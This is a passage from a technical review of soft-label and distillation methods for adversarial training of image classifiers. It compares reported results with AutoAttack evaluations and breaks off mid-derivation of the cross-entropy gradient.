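With a smoothed label, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is p_y − s instead of p_y − 1, where p_y is the network's probability for the true class and s is the label's value for that class. If p_y is 0.99, a hard label still pushes the logit up slightly, while a label with s = 0.9 pushes it down. If p_y is only 0.3, both labels push the logit up, with strengths 0.7 and 0.6. Smoothing therefore reverses the push on the correct logit only for images on which the network is already confident.

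Label smoothing may reduce robust overfitting. With hard labels, the network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident on the perturbed training images, even after this has stopped helping on test images. With smoothed labels, more confidence stops lowering the loss once it reaches the level set by the labels.

### Smoothing with and without early stopping

Lee and colleagues used plain label smoothing as a comparison for AVmixup, with the same networks, training attack and budget.

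| Dataset | s | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 (hard label) | 86.88% | 46.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 87.64% | 50.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 87.28% | 50.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 (hard label) | 61.29% | 25.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 61.77% | 27.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 62.10% | 28.81% |
| SVHN | 1.0 (hard label) | 92.40% | 58.22% |
| SVHN | 0.8 | 92.15% | 59.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.0 (hard label) | 41.67% | 13.14% |
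| Tiny ImageNet | 0.8 | 42.89% | 15.43% |

On CIFAR-10 with s = 0.8, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points and accuracy under PGD-20 rose by 4.5 points. Accuracy under the CW attack rose from 47.35% to 50.60%, so the gain was not limited to attacks on the cross-entropy loss.

Pang and colleagues found much smaller gains. They selected the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10 and also ran AutoAttack. They count smoothing upwards from zero, and their settings correspond to s from 1.0 down to about 0.6.

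| Network | s | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.0 (hard label) | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 82.69% | 54.04% | 48.76% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.8 | 82.73% | 54.22% | 49.20% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.7 | 82.51% | 54.34% | 49.24% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.6 | 82.39% | 54.13% | 48.83% |
| WRN-34-10 | 1.0 (hard label) | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.9 | 85.96% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
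| WRN-34-10 | 0.8 | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.7 | 85.99% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.6 | 86.19% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

The best setting raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points on ResNet-18 and 0.8 on the wide network, and clean accuracy barely changed. The smoothed networks were also slightly more robust in most settings against RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and so needs no gradients. The gain is therefore less likely to be an artefact of gradient masking, a known risk with label smoothing.

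Both groups trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, so their results under PGD-10 are roughly comparable. With s = 0.8, accuracy rose by 5.8 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment but by only 0.7 in Pang and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues' hard-label network began to overfit halfway through training, so much of their gain probably came from reducing overfitting, which early stopping also does. Lee and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.0002 instead of 0.0005. When Pang and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.0002, their hard-label network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.19% to 48.72%, a loss more than four times as large as the best gain from smoothing.

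Too much smoothing reduces the benefit. On ResNet-18, lowering s from 0.7 to 0.6 reduced AutoAttack accuracy by 0.4 points, and Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which s = 0.5 harmed robustness. On the wide network, PGD-10 accuracy kept rising as s fell to 0.6, but AutoAttack accuracy peaked at s = 0.8. Someone who tuned s with PGD alone would therefore smooth too much.

The benefit also shrank when Pang and colleagues combined smoothing with other improvements. They used WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide as WRN-34-10, and replaced its ReLU units with Softplus, a smooth alternative. Smoothing with s = 0.8 then lowered clean accuracy from 85.80% to 84.82% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.64% to 53.39%. With s = 0.9, both figures stayed within about 0.1 points of the hard-label results.

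### When a hard label is wrong as a distribution

Chengyu Dong and others argued in 2022 that adversarial training suffers from label noise even if every image is labelled with the right class. As Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) summarise the argument in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, an adversarial example inherits its label from the clean image, but the attack changes the image and so may change the class probabilities.

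Suppose that 95 out of 100 people would call a clean picture a cat and 5 would call it a dog, while 80 would call the attacked version a cat and 20 would call it a dog. "Cat" is still the best single answer for both, but as a probability distribution, the hard label is off by 0.05 for the clean picture and by 0.20 for the attacked one. A network that predicts 0.80 and 0.20 for the attacked picture has a loss of 0.22 on the hard label. It can lower that loss only by becoming overconfident, which a large network can do by memorising the picture. On this account, robust overfitting is partly the memorisation of noisy labels.

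The share of the overfitting this explains depends on how far the true probabilities move. At a budget of 8/255, human judgements may hardly change. The methods below replace human judgements with a network's predictions, which can shift under attack even when a person would notice nothing.

Hard labels can also be wrong for unperturbed images. *LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) gives the examples of handwritten digits that could pass for either of two numbers and ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. ImageNet also has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A car resembles a truck more than a frog, but both hard labels and label smoothing treat all wrong classes alike.

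Wu and colleagues cite evidence that uniformly random label errors harm robustness more than the errors human annotators make. They conclude that soft labels should reflect how similar the classes are. That evidence is only partly relevant to label smoothing, because it concerns images with wrong labels, whereas a smoothed label still gives the true class the highest probability.

### Temperature and teachers

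Distillation trains a network, the student, on the predictions of another network, the teacher. To control how soft those predictions are, the trainer divides the teacher's logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose an ordinary, very confident network gives a picture logits of 20 for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The temperature changes the label as follows.

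| T | Cat | Dog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 0.9999 | less than 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.014 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.073 |

At T = 5, the label is about as soft as one smoothed with s = 0.8, but it gives "dog" more than seven times the probability of "frog". At T = 15, most of the probability goes to irrelevant classes. As T grows further, the label approaches a uniform distribution.

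In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Tianlong Chen, Zhenyu Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a student network with two teachers of the same architecture. According to AI-SCHOLAR's summary of the paper, *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, the loss has three parts: the usual adversarial loss, a term that pulls the student towards an adversarially trained teacher, and a term that pulls it towards an ordinarily trained one. Tianlong Chen and colleagues suspected that networks overfit partly to adversarial examples from early in training, and intended the teachers' softer labels to prevent this.

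They combined the soft labels with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points late in training. They report a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than early stopping gives. The test on their code page uses PGD-20, which could overstate the gain. Because they report the combined method, we also can't tell how much the labels contribute without the averaging. Wu and colleagues' experiments make it possible to tell, but for a different kind of teacher.

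### Low-temperature distillation

Chen and Lee use a single teacher, trained in the ordinary way on clean images with hard labels. It labels the clean version of each image. Their method, low-temperature distillation (LTD), then puts this label in place of the hard one in the TRADES loss:

$$-\sum_k p^{\mathrm{teacher}}_{T,k}(x)\,\ln p_{\theta,k}(x)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

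The soft label affects the adversarial example only indirectly. The first term trains the student to match the label on the clean image, and the second trains it to make the same prediction on the attacked image. Only the teacher's temperature is adjusted, so the student's is the same in training and testing. In defensive distillation, changing the temperature between training and testing left the network with inflated logits that interfered with attacks.

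Chen and Lee tried several temperatures with WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, hard labels | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| LTD, T = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| LTD, T = 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| LTD, T = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| LTD, T = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| LTD, T = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| LTD, T = 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

At T = 5, LTD gained 2.0 points under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points, or by 0.7 using the 85.63% that Chen and Lee report elsewhere for what appears to be the same network. At T = 15, the network had the clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier and no robustness, although its robust accuracy during training was almost 100%. The best temperature is therefore not far from values that eliminate robustness, and accuracy against the training attack does not reveal the failure.

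The soft labels may not explain the whole gain. At T = 1, the labels of a confident CIFAR-10 teacher are nearly hard, yet accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.3 points above the baseline. Raising the temperature to 5 added only 0.7 points. The baseline is a published TRADES network that Chen and Lee did not retrain, so differences in training could account for much of the first 1.3 points. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on the same architecture with a higher weight decay and reached 85.48% clean accuracy and 53.80% under AutoAttack. Compared with that network, LTD's lead is half as large on clean images and shrinks to 1.3 points under AutoAttack.

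LTD also works with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to both its weights and the image. Chen and Lee compared the combination with published AWP networks of the same architecture, WRN-34-10. On ImageNet, they tested LTD without AWP against another group's adversarially trained networks.

| Dataset and network | Clean, baseline | Clean, LTD | AutoAttack, baseline | AutoAttack, LTD |
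|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 with AWP | 85.36% | 85.21% | 56.17% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 with AWP | 60.38% | 64.32% | 28.86% | 31.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 62.40% | 34.96% | 36.82% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | 68.46% | 68.10% | 38.14% | 42.08% |

The robustness gain is smallest on CIFAR-10 and larger on the datasets with more classes, where Chen and Lee expect images to be more ambiguous. But on ImageNet, the gain is twice as large for one network as for the other with the same images, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation.

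Lowering β trades some robustness for clean accuracy. With β = 3 instead of 6, the AWP version on CIFAR-10 reached 87.66% clean accuracy and 56.39% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the published AWP network's, and its robustness was slightly higher. This is the best evidence in these experiments that teacher labels can recover clean accuracy, though a fair test would also train AWP with hard labels at β = 3.

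Chen and Lee also tried an adversarially trained teacher. The student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell below 82%, which they considered unacceptable.

### Annealing self-distillation rectification

Wu and colleagues argue against using ordinary networks as teachers. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network was less confident on its mistakes and on images from CIFAR-100, most of whose classes it had never seen. Its predictions also changed less under attack. It was less confident on clean images too, so Wu and colleagues doubt that a robust network should imitate an ordinary teacher's confident predictions. Raising the temperature partly addresses this objection by making the ordinary teacher's labels less confident.

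In annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), the teacher is a running average of the student's weights, with τ = 0.995, so no network has to be trained in advance. The teacher labels the clean image, and training uses that label both to compute the attack and to update the student's weights on the adversarial version. On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training.

Because the teacher makes mistakes, the trainer mixes its prediction P with the hard label y:

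$$\tilde y=u_i\,P+(1-u_i)\,y,\qquad u_i=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(u-\big(\max_k P_k-P_y\big)\Big)$$

Here P_y is the probability the teacher gives to the true class. The weight u rises from 0.7 to 0.95 over training on CIFAR-10, as the teacher improves. If the teacher misclassifies an image, the weight for that image falls by the size of the error. Suppose u = 0.95 and the teacher gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.3 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.2 for "frog". The weight falls by 0.2 to 0.75, and the label becomes 0.475 cat, 0.375 dog and 0.15 frog. Without the correction, "dog" would have the highest probability in the label.

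The hard label also limits how much confidence the student and teacher lose during training. The student learns to match a softened version of the teacher's prediction, and the teacher then averages the student's new weights, so each round could make both less confident. If u were 1 and T above 1, the only stable prediction would be a uniform one. With the hard label included, if the student matches its label exactly and agrees with the teacher, and all wrong classes are equally likely, the stable probability for the true class is about 44% at the starting settings and 18% at the final ones. Real training need not reach these values, but ADR should produce a network with low confidence. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues find a higher average loss on hard labels than with ordinary adversarial training.

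The table gives results for ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images.

| Dataset | Training | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.52% | 48.81% | 83.77% | 43.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with ADR | 82.41% | 50.38% | 85.08% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.95% | 50.10% | 82.42% | 48.17% |
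| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with ADR | 83.40% | 51.02% | 83.76% | 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 55.81% | 24.95% | 56.58% | 19.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD with ADR | 56.10% | 26.87% | 56.95% | 24.23% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 45.87% | 18.06% | 49.35% | 15.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD with ADR | 48.19% | 19.46% | 47.65% | 18.83% |

With PGD training on CIFAR-10, ADR raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.0 points at the last checkpoint and 1.6 at the best one. It reduced robust overfitting, but the network still lost 3.2 points between the best checkpoint and the last. The gain at the best checkpoint is about twice what Pang and colleagues obtained from label smoothing on a ResNet-18 with nearly the same baseline accuracy. This suggests that the teacher's information about similar classes is useful, though the two experiments used different training schedules.

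### Separating the labels from the weight averaging

Every ADR teacher is also a weight-averaged network, so the trainer could evaluate it instead of the student. Wu and colleagues tested the soft labels and weight averaging separately and together on CIFAR-10.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.52% | 48.81% | 85.15% | 52.12% |
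| Weight averaging | 83.71% | 49.93% | 83.48% | 53.97% |
| ADR labels | 82.41% | 50.38% | 84.67% | 53.25% |
| ADR labels and weight averaging | 82.89% | 50.85% | 82.93% | 54.10% |
| Weight averaging and AWP | 82.91% | 50.72% | 87.42% | 55.01% |
| All three | 83.26% | 51.18% | 86.11% | 55.26% |

On ResNet-18, adding ADR labels to weight averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8. On the wide network, the labels raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6. When the wide network also used AWP, the gain was 0.3 points and the loss in clean accuracy was 1.3. Soft labels and weight averaging therefore seem to provide much of the same benefit, particularly on large networks. Wu and colleagues reused the ResNet-18 settings for the wide network, so better tuning might help.

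On CIFAR-100, the effect also depends on network size. On ResNet-18, adding the labels to weight averaging raised clean accuracy from 53.54% to 58.30% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.27% to 27.51%. On WRN-34-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 60.04% to 57.42% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 30.22% to 30.46%.

Wu and colleagues also list results for the method of Chengyu Dong and others, which takes its labels from an adversarially trained network. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 58.80% clean accuracy and 26.36% under AutoAttack. ADR without weight averaging or AWP reached 56.10% and 26.87%, so neither kind of teacher is better on both measures.

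The later *Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also avoids a separate teacher, refining the labels with the network being trained. It links robust overfitting to the memorisation of noisy labels. On CIFAR-10, it reports 82.9% clean accuracy and 51.2% under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, and 83.0% and 50.2% at the last. Overfitting therefore reduced robust accuracy by only one point, less than a third of the drop for ADR with PGD training.

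### RegMix

*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) uses the network's own current predictions as soft targets. Despite its name, the method does not blend images. It builds on FGSM-PGK, a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared difference between the network's predictions at two points near each image, where the attack starts and where it ends. This penalty treats the two predictions symmetrically.

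Liu and Ojha's adversarial mutual regularisation (AMR) replaces the squared difference with two KL terms. On CIFAR-10, a term with weight 50 pulls the final prediction towards the initial one, and a term with weight 20 pulls the initial prediction towards the final one. The direction matters because KL divergence is asymmetric. Between predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.23 one way and 0.31 the other. A second version, adversarial generalisation regularisation (AGR), adds another term with weight 20 that uses the prediction on the clean image as a target for the final adversarial prediction.

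The results below are from the best checkpoints, with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.65% | 52.27% | 48.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM-PGK | 81.58% | 55.31% | 49.51% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AMR | 81.43% | 56.13% | 49.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AGR | 80.08% | 56.83% | 49.86% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | FGSM-PGK | 81.27% | 59.18% | 52.36% |
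| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AMR | 84.43% | 60.26% | 52.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AGR | 83.43% | 60.60% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | FGSM-PGK | 56.27% | 32.83% | 26.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AGR | 53.57% | 32.95% | 27.42% |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AGR gained 1.5 points under PGD-50 but only 0.35 under AutoAttack, and it lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy. Compared with ordinary PGD training, AGR was 0.9 points more robust and 2.6 points less accurate on clean images. The wide network did better on clean images, but its FGSM-PGK baseline was unstable. Between the best and last checkpoints, the baseline's clean accuracy fell from 81.27% to 66.07%, while AGR's did not change.

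AGR, which adds the clean prediction as a target, was less accurate on clean images than AMR with both CIFAR-10 networks. Training updates the network through both predictions, so the extra term can also pull the clean prediction towards the less confident adversarial one. TRADES can lose clean accuracy in the same way when β is large.

Liu and Ojha also say that RegMix improves defence against stronger attacks, but their AutoAttack results for the wide network do not support this. At a budget of 16/255, AGR beat FGSM-PGK under PGD-10 (49.42% to 48.17%) but was slightly behind under AutoAttack (34.59% to 34.81%).

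## Defences that combined weaker training attacks with soft labels

Combining soft labels with a full PGD attack raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about two points under AutoAttack. Papers published between 2018 and 2020 reported much larger gains for four other methods, with robust accuracy 10 to 22 points above that of Mądry and colleagues' network and higher clean accuracy. Three of these methods used soft labels and a single attack step in training. The fourth kept hard labels but stopped its attack early. When Croce and Hein tested all four with AutoAttack, they were 7 to 15 points less robust than the Mądry network.

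### Bilateral adversarial training

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, wanted to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. They found that training with two large PGD steps gave almost the same robustness as training with seven small ones (46.2% and 47.2% under PGD-100). They also found that the squared gradient of the loss with respect to a test image averaged 3.8 in an adversarially trained network and 395 in an ordinary one. They concluded that small gradients might matter more than a strong training attack.

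Their method perturbs both the image and the label:

1. Add random noise to the image, within the budget.
2. Find the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability, called the most confusing class.
3. Take one step of size ε that lowers the loss for that class, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Soften the label in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Train on the altered image and label, with no clean images in the batch.

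The cross-entropy loss rises most when the label moves probability to classes that the network considers unlikely. Wang and Zhang therefore give wrong class k the probability

$$q_k=\frac{1-q_y}{K-1}\cdot\frac{v_k-v_{\min}+\xi}{\bar v-v_{\min}+\xi},\qquad v_k=-\ln p_k$$

Here p_k is the network's probability for class k, v_min and v̄ are the smallest and average v_k among the wrong classes, and ξ is a small constant such as 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they set q_y, the probability of the true class, to nine times the largest wrong-class probability.

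If a three-class network classifies a picture of a cat with probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.01 for "frog", the label becomes 0.90 for "cat", 0.10 for "frog" and almost nothing for "dog". Distillation would instead give "dog" more weight than "frog". If all the wrong classes are equally likely, the formula reduces to label smoothing, with s = 0.5 for ten classes.

Wang and Zhang tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, using WRN-28-10 and a budget of 8/255.

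| Training attack | Label | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Hard | 89.9% | 43.4% |
| One step | Smoothed, s = 0.5 | 91.1% | 53.3% |
| One step | Adversarial | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| Seven steps | Hard | 88.0% | 47.6% |
| Seven steps | Adversarial | 86.8% | 53.2% |

With the one-step attack, softening the labels raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 10 to 12 points. Pang and colleagues gained less than one point from label smoothing under AutoAttack, so most of the PGD-20 gain is unlikely to be real robustness.

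The highest scores came from networks trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Averaged over three runs, these had 93.0% clean accuracy and 58.0% under a 100-step CW attack at 8/255. Networks trained at 8/255 had 90.8% and 51.9%. It would be surprising if training on smaller perturbations really gave better protection against larger ones. The two bilateral models that Croce and Hein tested had clean accuracies of 92.80% and 92.82%, so they were probably trained at 4/255. If so, part of their high clean accuracy came from the smaller budget.

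On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, one-step training suffered badly from gradient masking, so Wang and Zhang switched to two steps. Their bilateral ResNet-152 reached 63.9% clean accuracy and 7.4% under PGD-100, about the same as an earlier network trained with thirty steps (62.3% and 7.3%), and took far less computation to train. But it kept less accuracy when the attack aimed at randomly chosen classes, 26.6% compared with 41.7% for the earlier network.

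### Feature scattering

When a one-step attack uses the correct label, the perturbation can reveal that label, and the network then learns to classify by the perturbation instead of the image. One of Wang and Zhang's networks, trained with FGSM and no random start, correctly classified 99.1% of FGSM examples but only 55.2% of clean images and none of the PGD-7 examples.

The same two researchers tried to avoid this with an attack that ignores labels. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, perturb a whole batch at once. The attack tries to move the batch's features as far as possible from those of the clean batch. It measures that distance by finding the cheapest way to match clean images with perturbed ones:

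$$D=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\Big(1-\cos\big(h(x_i),h(x'_j)\big)\Big)$$

The function h gives the network's features, and T_ij is the share of clean image i matched to perturbed image j. With n images in the batch, the shares for each image add up to 1/n.

Suppose a batch contains one cat and one dog. Each perturbed image is 0.3 from its own clean version, but the perturbed dog is 0.1 from the clean cat and the perturbed cat is 0.2 from the clean dog. Matching each perturbed image with its own clean version gives an average distance of 0.30, and matching it with the other animal's clean version gives 0.15, so D is 0.15. Making the cat and dog swap places therefore adds little to D, even though the network would then misclassify both.

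In each update, the trainer adds random noise to every image, computes the matching, and takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises D. The network then trains on the perturbed images with their original labels, smoothed to s = 0.5.

Zhang and Wang compared several perturbations on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, keeping the other settings the same.

| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
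|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| One step, using the label | 86.9% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| One step, each image matched with itself | 87.4% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

Matching across the batch accounts for most of the reported gain. Compared with matching each image to itself, it raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and accuracy under the CW attack by 10 points. But the network trained on random noise instead of attacks kept 29.9% accuracy under PGD-20, while an ordinary network kept 0.0%. The noise-trained network lost another 11.6 points when the attack ran for 100 steps, so PGD-20 overstated robustness for at least one network in the comparison. The main model has a published AutoAttack result but these variants do not, and it is unclear whether matching across the batch made the network more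 robust at all.

### Adversarial interpolation training

Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation training, from 2019, pairs images as mixup does but keeps each image within the attack budget. The trainer pairs every image x_i with another image x_j from the same batch and does the following:

1. Add random noise to x_i, within the budget.
2. Compute the network's features for the noisy image and for x_j.
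3. Take one step of size ε that brings the first set of features closer to the second, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Mix the label of x_i with the complement of the label of x_j, which spreads probability equally over every class except that of x_j.
5. Train on the new image and label.

In symbols, the method looks for

$$\tilde x_i\approx\arg\min_{\|x-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(h(x),h(x_j)\big),\qquad \tilde y_i=(1-a)\,y_i+a\,\frac{1-y_j}{K-1}$$

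where d is a distance between features and a is the weight on the complement.

The image's features therefore move towards those of x_j, but its colours may not. In the earlier example, mixing with a picture of a dog moved a colour value in a picture of a cat from 200 to 170. Adversarial interpolation would keep that value between 192 and 208, and may raise it, away from the dog's value, if that makes the features more like the dog's.

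The label also depends on the other image, but it moves away from that image's class. With a = 0.5 and ten classes, the cat paired with a dog gets a label of 0.556 for "cat", zero for "dog" and 0.056 for each of the other eight classes. Mixup with equal weights would give "dog" 0.5. The difference makes sense because a mixup image contains half a dog, while a cat altered by 8/255 still looks like a cat to a person. M-TLAT instead adds the target class to the label for small perturbations.

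Averaged over many pairings, these labels amount to ordinary label smoothing. If x_j is equally likely to come from any of the ten classes, every class receives an average of 0.1 from the complement. The average label for the cat is then 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for each other class, the same as AVmixup's label for an ordinary adversarial example.

For any single pairing, however, the label contains more information than the average. A perturbation that moves the features towards a dog comes with a label that rules out "dog". The network can lower its loss by treating traces of that perturbation as evidence against "dog", without getting better at recognising cats. Bilateral training creates a similar incentive, because its attack targets the most confusing class, to which its label gives almost no probability. This incentive could make a network look robust to attacks that resemble the training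 attack while leaving it vulnerable to others. The overall accuracy figures are not enough to tell whether this happened.

Zhang and Xu released their *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"* with a trained CIFAR-10 model. Of the four models compared below, it had the highest reported robust accuracy, at 68.7%, and the largest drop under AutoAttack, to 36.45%.

### Sensible adversarial learning

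In *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Kim and Wang (2022) weaken the training attack by stopping it early. Their argument starts from the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable class for an input and so makes the fewest errors on clean data. A "sensible" attack may not push an image across this classifier's decision boundary. Kim and Wang prove that the Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error under such attacks, provided the network can represent it.

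Their example has two classes, one in each half of a unit square. Suppose 60% of the data lie in the right half and an attacker can move a point by 0.1. The Bayes classifier puts the boundary in the middle and has 100% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy. The most robust classifier puts it 0.1 further left, where there are fewer points, and has 92% clean accuracy and 84% robust accuracy. Sensible training favours the first classifier, so the theory predicts some loss of robustness.

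Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so in practice the trainer relies on the network's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, the procedure for each image is:

1. Leave the image unchanged if the network misclassifies it.
2. Otherwise, run up to ten PGD steps of size 2/255.
3. If the probability of the true class falls below a threshold c, go back one step and stop.
4. Train on the result with the ordinary hard label.

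Suppose c = 0.5 and successive attack steps lower the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.88, 0.74, 0.56 and 0.38. The trainer goes back to the image with a probability of 0.56, the last one above c, which has a loss of 0.58. Full PGD might have reached a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 3.0. Setting c = 1 gives ordinary training, and c = 0 gives essentially PGD training. The method therefore resembles a mixed batch in which the strength of the attack on each image depends on the network's confidence.

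Replacing the Bayes classifier with the current network weakens the theoretical case. The attack stops when the network's prediction becomes uncertain, even if the altered image still clearly belongs to its original class. The network most needs to train on these images. Kim and Wang accept that changes of 8/255 rarely alter the true class, but argue that stopping the attack early also helps when a network is too small to fit every adversarial example.

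Their 2022 paper reports lower robustness than the earlier version. Croce and Hein list an originally reported accuracy of 57.23% for the model they tested. In the 2022 paper, a WRN-34-10 trained with c = 0.5 has 90.96% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD-100 with five restarts, compared with 84.92% and 55.40% for TRADES. Kim and Wang describe their robustness as comparable to that of other methods, but it is 6.3 points lower than TRADES. The comparison uses FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool lowered accuracy by less than half a point on most of the networks, including TRADES.

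### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein obtained the following results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last two columns compare each method with the Mądry network.

| Method | Network | Clean | Reported robust | AutoAttack | Clean gain | AutoAttack loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | – | – |
| Feature scattering | WRN-28-10 | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 2.84 | 7.40 |
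| Adversarial interpolation | WRN-28-10 | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 3.11 | 7.59 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | WRN-34-10 | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% | 4.37 | 9.82 |
| Bilateral | WRN-28-10 | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% | 5.66 | 14.69 |

The four methods' accuracy under AutoAttack was 23 to 32 points lower than reported, compared with only 3 points lower for the Mądry network. The second bilateral model's accuracy fell further, from 66.9% to 26.93%.

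These defences did raise clean accuracy, but they lost between 2.2 and 2.6 points of robust accuracy for each point gained. Adding clean images to the batch can give a better trade-off. The wide network that Wang, Mo and colleagues trained on equal amounts of clean and adversarial loss had 0.7 points less clean accuracy than feature scattering but 8.2 points more robust accuracy.

WRN-28-10 has six fewer layers than WRN-34-10. Baselines on WRN-28-10 also vary, with PGD training reaching 85.7% clean accuracy in Zhang and Wang's version and 88.0% in Wang and Zhang's. Against these baselines, feature scattering's gain in clean accuracy would be 4.3 or 2.0 points, respectively, instead of 2.8.

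Network size is unlikely to explain the loss of robustness. *Fast is better than free* (2020) also trained with one attack step, but with hard labels, and its much smaller pre-activation ResNet-18 kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. One-step training therefore does not have to reduce robustness by 7 points or more. Soft labels don't have to either, because Pang and colleagues used them with full PGD and lost no robustness. The three one-step methods may have lost robustness because of how they combined their attacks and labels, or because of their attack objectives. Sensible adversarial learning used neither a one-step attack nor soft labels, so its early stopping is the most likely cause of its loss.

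### The four models on RobustBench

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked 99 CIFAR-10 models by their best known robust accuracy, including one ordinary network in last place. The Mądry network ranked 79th, above feature scattering (88th), adversarial interpolation (89th), sensible adversarial learning (91st) and bilateral training (93rd). No attack had lowered those four methods' results since 2020.

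Newer models score higher than them on both measures. The top entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, though it uses a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic images. A fairer comparison is with *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), which trained a WRN-34-10 without extra images. That model has 88.71% clean accuracy and 57.81% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower than feature scattering's, but its robust accuracy is 21.2 points higher.

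## Why early tests overrated models trained with soft labels and interpolation

Soft labels help explain why AutoAttack lowered the four defences' accuracy so far below the published figures. They keep a network's logits small and make those of the wrong classes nearly equal. On such a network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can send PGD in a poor direction.

### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

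To attack an image x with the correct class y, PGD computes how the loss changes with each colour value. Croce and Hein express this gradient through the logit z_i and the probability p_i of each class i. Because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, their expression can be rearranged as

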